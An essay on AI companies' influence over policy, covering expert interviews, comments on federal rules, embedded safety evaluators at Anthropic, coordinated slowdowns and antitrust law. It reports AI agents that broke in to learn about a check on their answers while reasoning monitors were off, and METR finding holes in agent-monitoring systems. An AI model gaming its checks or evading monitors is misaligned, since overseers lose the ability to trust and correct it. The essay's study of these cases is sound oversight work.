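AT&T's influence left a record of tariffs and rulings, but much of the AI industry's influence is informal, so researchers have had to ask the people who see it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about American AI policy with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviews, held in January and February 2024, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

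| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish voluntary safety policies, which become the starting point for laws. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with officials. |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for money and computing power. |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. |
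| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to famous technology executives. |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events. |

Setting the agenda includes choosing what to measure. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, which leaves out the effects on jobs and inequality. Officials who are right about a policy can also lose an argument over technical details. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over those details, and compared debating them to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

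Status affects whom officials believe. Early in 2024, an expert at a research organisation described executives who dismiss critics from outside the industry as "old" and say that the people who build AI aren't worried about it. By the autumn of 2026, some of the best-known builders were warning of disaster, but officials were still deferring to the authority of people who build AI. The expertise is often real, which makes it hard to discount. The former staffer recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange's witnesses, who had been senior officials, gave Congress useful information mixed with claims that suited the company.

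Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, which is nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleges. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought the idea made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already kept newcomers out. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy yet.

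The counts are the number of interviews in which a channel was identified as important. They don't measure how much any channel changed a law. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample wasn't random. The interviews are more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for measuring it.

### Evidence in public comments

Companies can try to influence American federal rules through written comments, which are open to inspection. Before an agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite these comments and consider them. Critics have worried that companies could use this procedure for *information capture*, overwhelming officials with more technical material than anyone else can supply or check.

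Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this by examining what commenters cited. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They kept 2,664 of these after removing short comments, mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had marked by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect.

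Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every type of commenter cited preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review), which made up nearly half of the research cited. All groups cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture.

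That is reassuring about one procedure, but citations only partly measure a company's advantage. A developer can describe internal test results that nobody else has seen, and such a claim may impress an official more than ten published papers. The researchers also had to leave out 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, and they didn't study private meetings. A citation in a comment also doesn't show that an official used it. The researchers describe another researcher's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

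### When more competitors tell a regulator less

Rival companies may not expose each other's false claims to a regulator, and Callander and Li (2024) explain why in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*. In their model, a regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. One incumbent already profits from the old technology, while entrants profit only if she approves the new one. Each company has a version of the new product, and the company with the best version takes the whole market. The companies know how good the products are, but the regulator knows only the probabilities, so she listens to their recommendations, which she cannot check.

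An entrant with the best product will always ask for approval, even if the product is bad for society, because it earns nothing otherwise. Because the incumbent has something to lose, it recommends approval only if the new technology beats the old one and its own version would win the market. The regulator can therefore trust its recommendation. Its opposition is harder to interpret, since it will also oppose an excellent technology if a competitor would win the market.

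To see the effect of competition, suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the old one, independently of the others. With *n* companies, the best new product beats the old one with probability 1 − ½ⁿ. The incumbent owns that product one time in *n*, so it recommends approval with probability (1 − ½ⁿ) ÷ *n*.

| Companies, including the incumbent | Chance that the best new product beats the old one | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
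|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator who cares above all about avoiding harm will approve the technology only when the incumbent does. As more companies join the market, she becomes less likely to allow the technology, even though it is more likely to be worth having.

Callander and Li think this helps explain how the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which dominated AM radio, delayed FM. From the 1930s RCA warned the FCC that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing stations and with television. The FCC couldn't test these warnings, and its restrictions held FM back for well over a decade. In their model, this can happen even when the regulator is neither corrupt nor lazy. Some of the incumbent's warnings are also true, because some of the technologies it opposes really are bad.

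Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI. It assumes that society can't easily withdraw the technology or try it out on a small scale, and that the threat of lawsuits isn't enough to make companies careful. That may fit the most advanced AI, but many ordinary AI products can go through small trials. The model also assumes that companies stay silent when they have nothing to gain from speaking. Callander and Li acknowledge another possible outcome, in which all the companies tell the truth, but consider it unrealistic.

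The model's assumption that harm occurs only when the winning product's quality falls below some level also fits AI badly. Under that assumption, more competitors make harm less likely. With ten companies in the example, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%, and only an extraordinarily cautious regulator would refuse at those odds. But higher quality may not make an AI system safer, because the same capability can attract customers and make the system dangerous.

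Callander and Li suggest three ways to get more information from the incumbent or to need less of it. A regulator could delay competition in the new technology, encourage more competition in the old market, or let the incumbent buy the company with the best product. Delay and takeovers work partly by giving the incumbent a larger share of the gains, which is an awkward way to get honest information. Their model assumes the regulator can't verify what companies tell her, so it offers no advice for one who can. Outside evaluation of AI models is an attempt to make that verification possible.

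### What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

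An *embedded evaluator* is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in September 2026, as part of his plan for slowing frontier AI development, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do some of this work. Embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They may also report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

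METR's recent work gives a better idea of what such people can publish. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had only piloted informal evaluations and had no formal arrangements with companies. By 2026 it was reading documents that weren't public. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and judged whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they concealed anything important. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also shared a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The report under review relied substantially on evidence that remains private.

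Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report on AI agents that might act against their developers. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. This arrangement protects METR's conclusions more than it protects readers' ability to check them. To compensate, METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, but readers who distrust METR have no way to verify this.

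### METR and its donors

Sacks and other critics distrust METR. Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The American Conservative makes the charge in more detail, saying that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

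METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, isn't listed under either name. But the list ends with "many others", so it neither confirms nor refutes the magazine's claim.

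The list does confirm a different tie, as METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, for recommending grants to it. Sacks is therefore right that METR has a link to an Anthropic investor. How much the link matters depends partly on how much money was involved, and METR doesn't publish amounts for each donor. METR's *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it would probably survive losing any but its largest donors.

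METR has also tightened its policy. In an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named elizabethbarnes, apparently METR's founder Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The present ban is much stricter, which suggests that METR saw the same problem its critics did.

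The companies still give METR significant free use of their models, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering, and they decide whether to let its staff in. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the companies, whoever pays its salaries. This dependence probably matters more than a donor's shares in Anthropic. It also applies to OpenAI and the other companies METR visits, so it wouldn't necessarily lead METR to favour Anthropic over them.

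METR has published some findings that embarrass the companies whose systems it tests. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. In October it announced similar findings about OpenAI, from a joint exercise with Redwood Research, another research group. These reports are some evidence against the charge that METR protects Anthropic, though a company may be more willing to accept criticism of faults it can fix than criticism of its plans.

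### The Accenture contract

The American Conservative also writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't support that. The announcement says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this kind of work over that period, but not how much of Anthropic's share would go to Accenture.

Anthropic is nevertheless paying its own evaluator. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company will fund Accenture's work directly for now but hopes to eventually replace this funding with pooled or government money. METR would use its own funds for a pilot it was discussing with Anthropic. The Accenture agreement allows Accenture to work for other developers and Anthropic to bring in more evaluators.

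Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt sales Accenture expects. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a partnership under which 30,000 Accenture employees would train to use Anthropic's Claude and help clients adopt it. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It has also projected that its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in a year.

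On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture plainly fails the condition about other business. METR appears to meet all three, unless free access to models counts as a reward and a company would withdraw it after a bad review.

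Accenture's size does not guarantee its independence from Anthropic, because the people who write the report may depend on one client far more than their employer does. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, which is about $70 billion. But Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

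### Close access and distance

The Hugging Face investigation is the best recent argument for close access. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. According to the public account, systems that monitor the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI hadn't switched them on for these tests. Someone testing the finished model from outside could hardly have discovered that.

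Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, shows that supervisors can become deferential when they work closely with the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they worked in, and one person he interviewed said they had seen this begin within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors were public employees with legal powers, and no bank could dismiss them, whereas embedded evaluators lack both legal powers and protection from dismissal while the arrangement rests on Anthropic's promise.

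Working without inside access has other advantages. An outsider who uses only published information can print all of it, and readers can check the reasoning. Outsiders also can't leak a developer's secrets if they don't hold any. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models already open to the public, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could cite such incidents as a sound reason to limit access, or use them as a pretext. AT&T's engineers also had a sound reason for concern, but it took an independent panel to establish that the company didn't need to supply the safeguard itself.

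Evaluators can investigate a company while someone else decides what counts as safe. METR can find out whether the monitors were running, and a public body with no staff inside OpenAI can decide whether a company may run such a test without monitors. Part 68 divided the work similarly, with manufacturers doing the testing and the FCC setting the limits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. If the evaluators also wrote the standard, companies would have to satisfy the same few people at every stage, and anyone who doubted those people would have no separate standard to apply.

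## Agreements among leading firms to slow development

Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies partly so that rivals can check on one another. He proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A company that slowed down alone might lose customers to a faster rival. The leading developers therefore have a reason to slow down together, but in most industries competitors who agree to hold back their products are a cartel.

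### Why a company might slow only if its rival does

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it slows too. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing, so it races. B faces the same choice. Both do best by slowing together, but each has to trust the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A gets 3*p* on average by slowing and 1 + *p* by racing, so it slows only when *p* is above one half.

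Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. An evaluator who could see both companies' training runs might be enough to produce a slowdown, because neither company wants to cheat once it knows the other is keeping its promise. The problem is harder if racing alone has a higher payoff. If the 2s in the table were 4s, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would then need a penalty of more than 1 for breaking the promise, as well as someone to detect it.

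In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks developers would have huge incentives to defect from a pause. He notes that a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training its largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Both games can end with no one pausing, so the episode doesn't show which one the companies are playing.

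An agreement also affects people who don't sign it. The next table uses invented numbers to show how each group's position might change if both developers slowed instead of racing.

| Who is affected | If the danger is large | If the danger is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| The two developers together | +4 | +4 |
| Their customers | −5 | −5 |
| A rival that the agreement holds back | −1 | −1 |
| The public, through fewer accidents | +6 | 0 |
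| Total | +4 | −2 |

The developers gain because they spend less on training and feel less pressure to cut prices. Customers wait longer for better models and pay more for the ones they have. The developers would sign whether or not the danger is real, so their willingness to agree is no evidence that it is. With these numbers, society gains only if preventing the accidents is worth more than 2.

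If two leading developers agree to slow down but the agreement doesn't bind a rival, the rival gains from it and may catch up and restart the race. So whether the two developers fear accidents or competition, they want to bind their rivals too. Safety justifies this only for rivals whose models are dangerous or soon will be.

### Amodei's two essays

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reached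 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Frontier developers would accept embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. He expected the agreement among companies to raise legal problems. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the American government mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

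The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that such an agreement could set checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before going further. The companies could also limit their computing power for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei calls for a law and sets out five principles, which the Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its release, training or internal use. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.

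The remaining two principles concern speed. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Unless "much more capable" is defined carefully, a developer might advance in steps too small to trigger any wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. In September Amodei had considered limits on computing power as an alternative. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026) points out that such limits would have directly reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. He thinks the powers Amodei now wants for the government come close to requiring a licence to train models.

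The proposed law would apply to frontier developers but not to smaller companies. Amodei adds that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. However, Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, agrees with Amodei about lawsuits and the states, but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he promotes a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

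OpenAI published its own plan a few hours after Amodei's sequel. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise that limit as safeguards improve. Parekh observes that the plan includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead". In the post, which Townhall reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they claimed their lead was widening. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down, and he would support them.

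This argument is strong even if their lead is small. A company that believes its next model could cause a catastrophe has a reason not to build it, whatever its rivals do. Sacks also considers restraint good business, so in the first table's terms he claims that a company gets more than 0 by slowing alone. If it gets more than 1, slowing is its best choice whatever its rival does, and the companies don't need an agreement.

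Sacks therefore rejected the idea that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, and saw no reason for the leading firms' preferred evaluators to police companies behind the frontier. The leading firms' own warnings support this last point, because they mostly concern models that only those firms can build. He thought that demanding regulation as a condition for slowing down would look like blackmail, whereas slowing down first would earn the companies goodwill for later negotiations.

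The usual argument against one company slowing alone is that a careful company would lose its lead to a less careful one. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to deliberate. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which shows that a company can stop alone. But OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, and now cites this as a reason for common standards.

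### How much time a lead can buy

According to Diario TI, Amodei says that American laboratories are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader is three months ahead, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model would use up about half of that lead. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research, which would use up about a sixth. A 90-day wait would use up all of it if work stopped completely, but the developer could keep working with older models, so the real loss would be smaller. By this rough estimate, Sacks is right that a leader can lose a few weeks, and perhaps even observe one of Amodei's proposed waits, without losing its lead.

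But Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. If a company with a three-month lead paused for a year, it would end up nine months behind its nearest rival, and the rival would reach the same capability only three months later than the company would have. That is the best argument for coordination, and it depends on the other American laboratories being as close as Amodei says. If Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, they can gain more time by themselves and have less reason to ask for rules that bind others.

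The same estimates also cast doubt on Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, a year's delay would erase even a 12-month lead. Amodei would add export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad, but to preserve the lead, these would have to slow China by about as much as the agreement slowed the United States. Otherwise China would have to join the agreement, which Sacks considers very unlikely.

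As an alternative, Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But if the two companies are a duopoly and took him literally, their agreement would be the sort that antitrust law exists to prevent.

### What antitrust law allows

On 18 September, five days after Sacks's post, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make those products. They claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination happened largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety,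 but call joint restraint a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. Public approval of an idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the companies also committed to act.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few types of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. A promise by rivals to stop training or releasing better models looks a lot like a limit on output.

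Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead expects courts to be just as unwilling to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous, though he says they might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by test results, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies.

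Other lawyers are more hopeful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He also thinks they are protected by the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge believes the companies harmed their case by announcing a slowdown instead of joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. A real safety project would be easier to defend than a bare promise to go slower, but describing a slowdown as joint safety work won't help if that work is a pretext.

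The legal risk also depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal pact between the companies carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notices and penalties that would make it effective would also prove in court that it existed.

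Firms that lost an antitrust case over a joint slowdown could owe plaintiffs three times the damages they suffered. State attorneys general can also sue regardless of what federal officials think, so the firms would face legal risk even if the White House clearly endorsed the slowdown.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, development and production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Companies could therefore jointly study how to monitor AI agents. But the Act's protection, which the law firm Holland & Knight calls partial, doesn't generally cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, and restricting that research is the main purpose of a pacing agreement.

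A rule set by the government would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a rule. The Supreme Court decided this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against heavy trucks to damage the trucking business. The subscribers who sued the AI companies don't object to them asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

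The customers in the second table lose 5 whether the companies agree to slow down or Congress orders them to. A public rule lets those customers object before it takes effect and lets officials change it afterwards, but the companies may still have written it to serve their own interests.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

American officials responded unfavorably to the request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to coordinate until Congress passes a law. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking for a "broad" exemption,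 which is harder to justify than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead that the companies' safety talks be carefully structured until Washington has better leadership. Sam Altman had also said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on making AI development safer.

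Existing law permits much of this work. Companies can share methods for detecting a runaway agent, publish their safety policies, and hire the same auditor, as long as each decides for itself when to train and release its models. An exemption matters mainly for promises about the speed of development. If the race is a stag hunt, trustworthy information about rivals might be enough, and Hanley and Rao would be right that the companies don't need an exemption. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies need enforceable promises, which are the kind most likely to be illegal.

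Clearer official guidance would also help. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed guidance under which officials would judge honest safety research by the rule of reason.

The US government could mediate an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The President must first find a threat to national defence, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that companies could coordinate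 supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would take a long time, and it would be of little use under a president who calls the danger a hoax.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Sincere and greedy companies may sign the same agreement, so it is better judged by its terms than by their motives. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told federal officials in 2026 that coordination alone shouldn't decide an antitrust case. It wanted them to ask whether a collaboration was likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation.

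A safety agreement should restrict the dangerous activity and little else. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to using a new model to build its successors, and wouldn't by itself prevent a company from selling the model or cutting its price. Customers would therefore lose less than under a joint ban on releases. The agreement should also leave companies free to be safer than it requires. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, while they worked together on cleaner engines, not to do better than the law demanded.

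When the restriction ends and who decides that also matter. A cartel's members gain from every extra month, so they have no reason to set an end date. Amodei's proposed wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, but an agency could extend it, so the law would need a maximum length or a clear test for ending it. As aicentral points out, a company that helps to set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model may pass it. Amodei would leave that decision to an agency, while OpenAI's plan relies on standards that the developers agree on among themselves. On this point OpenAI's plan looks more like a cartel, even though it is less demanding.

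Outsiders can check an agreement only if the companies publish its terms. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A published number is harder to manipulate than a private judgement. But companies would have to calculate perplexity the same way on the same text, and a company with a very different kind of AI might have no comparable score. OpenAI says in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, which will be hard if perplexity is central to them.

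Newcomers are the hardest group to treat fairly. The state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. If the rules apply only to the leading companies, a newcomer could later build, without supervision, the same model that the leaders had to hold back. If they apply to every model above a set capability level, newcomers will face tests that the leaders have already paid to pass and may have helped to write. The leaders could reduce that burden by sharing their safety methods with newcomers, which antitrust law doesn't forbid. If they wanted the rule but kept the methods to themselves, it would be hard to dispute Sacks's word for them.

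## Safety arguments used to avoid regulation

A company that wants no regulation can also use a technical safety problem to argue its case. It can say that the science is too young for binding law, that its engineers already have a safeguard, or that its own published promises are enough. Any of these claims may be true. Tests for loss of control are still unreliable, for example, so a law that required a particular test might well require the wrong one. But a company can easily argue that the science is too young, and can keep doing so indefinitely, because researchers can always ask for more research.

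### Safeguards offered in place of legal duties

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines six techniques that companies present as protecting the public but can also weaken regulation. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the law professor Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks such as Napster responded to copyright law. A company can avoid a law by redesigning its product so that the law no longer clearly applies, or it can get the law changed, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology to do both.

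| Technique | How companies present it | What it can help them resist |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Privacy and security | Privacy laws, on the argument that encrypted data is no longer personal |
| Decentralised training | Privacy and shared benefits | Data-protection law and official access to training data |
| Synthetic (computer-generated) data | Privacy and less bias | Consent rules and copyright |
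| Open-source release | Innovation and shared research | Duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047, through exemptions |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | Scientific rigour | Binding safety rules, in favour of voluntary commitments |
| Automated alignment | Safety without constant human input | Human oversight and clear legal liability |

Two examples of avoiding regulation involve techniques that protect privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Neither company saw the other's customer records, but Google still learned which advertisements worked. In decentralised training, users' devices do part of the computing and send back only the results, so the company never holds the raw data. Google told European officials in 2021 that such methods would make it difficult to comply with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements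 or to give regulators direct access to datasets. Google was right about the technical difficulty, because a company can't hand over data it never collected. But that doesn't mean officials should drop the requirement, since they could ask for another way to check what went into the model.

Google also asked for the Act to exclude open-source software, and the final text exempts much of it. "Open source" has no settled meaning in AI, which gives companies a reason to stretch it. Meta uses the term for its Llama models, though critics dispute that they qualify.

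For safety rules, the most important case is evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. Companies describe them as rigorous enough to trigger safeguards under their own policies but too "nascent" to support legislation. These claims are compatible, because a company can revise its policy next month if a test turns out to be bad, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. That is an objection to writing a particular test into law, but it is a poor objection to a law that requires companies to test their models, publish their methods and follow their own plans.

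The evidence on alignment is weaker. A European Parliament document said that Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks answers against written principles, "ensures" that the model follows those principles. This shows officials repeating a developer's optimistic language, but Yew and Judge don't identify a company that used the method to resist a law. They also don't claim that any of the six techniques fails to protect people. Encryption, for example, keeps thieves out of private messages whatever a company's reasons for adopting it.

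### What OpenAI asked for in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He asked senators not to burden smaller companies.

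OpenAI had made a different request to the European officials negotiating the AI Act, which would put duties such as documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. *Time* published the paper in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. Eight days after his testimony in Washington, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

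OpenAI may have changed its mind between the paper and the testimony, since ChatGPT came out in between and made the company's technology look much more powerful. But that doesn't explain the threat to leave Europe, which came after the testimony. OpenAI's support for licensing and its objection to the European rules are easier to reconcile given what each would have covered. A licence for very capable models would mostly have affected products it had yet to build, while the European duties could have applied to what it was already selling.

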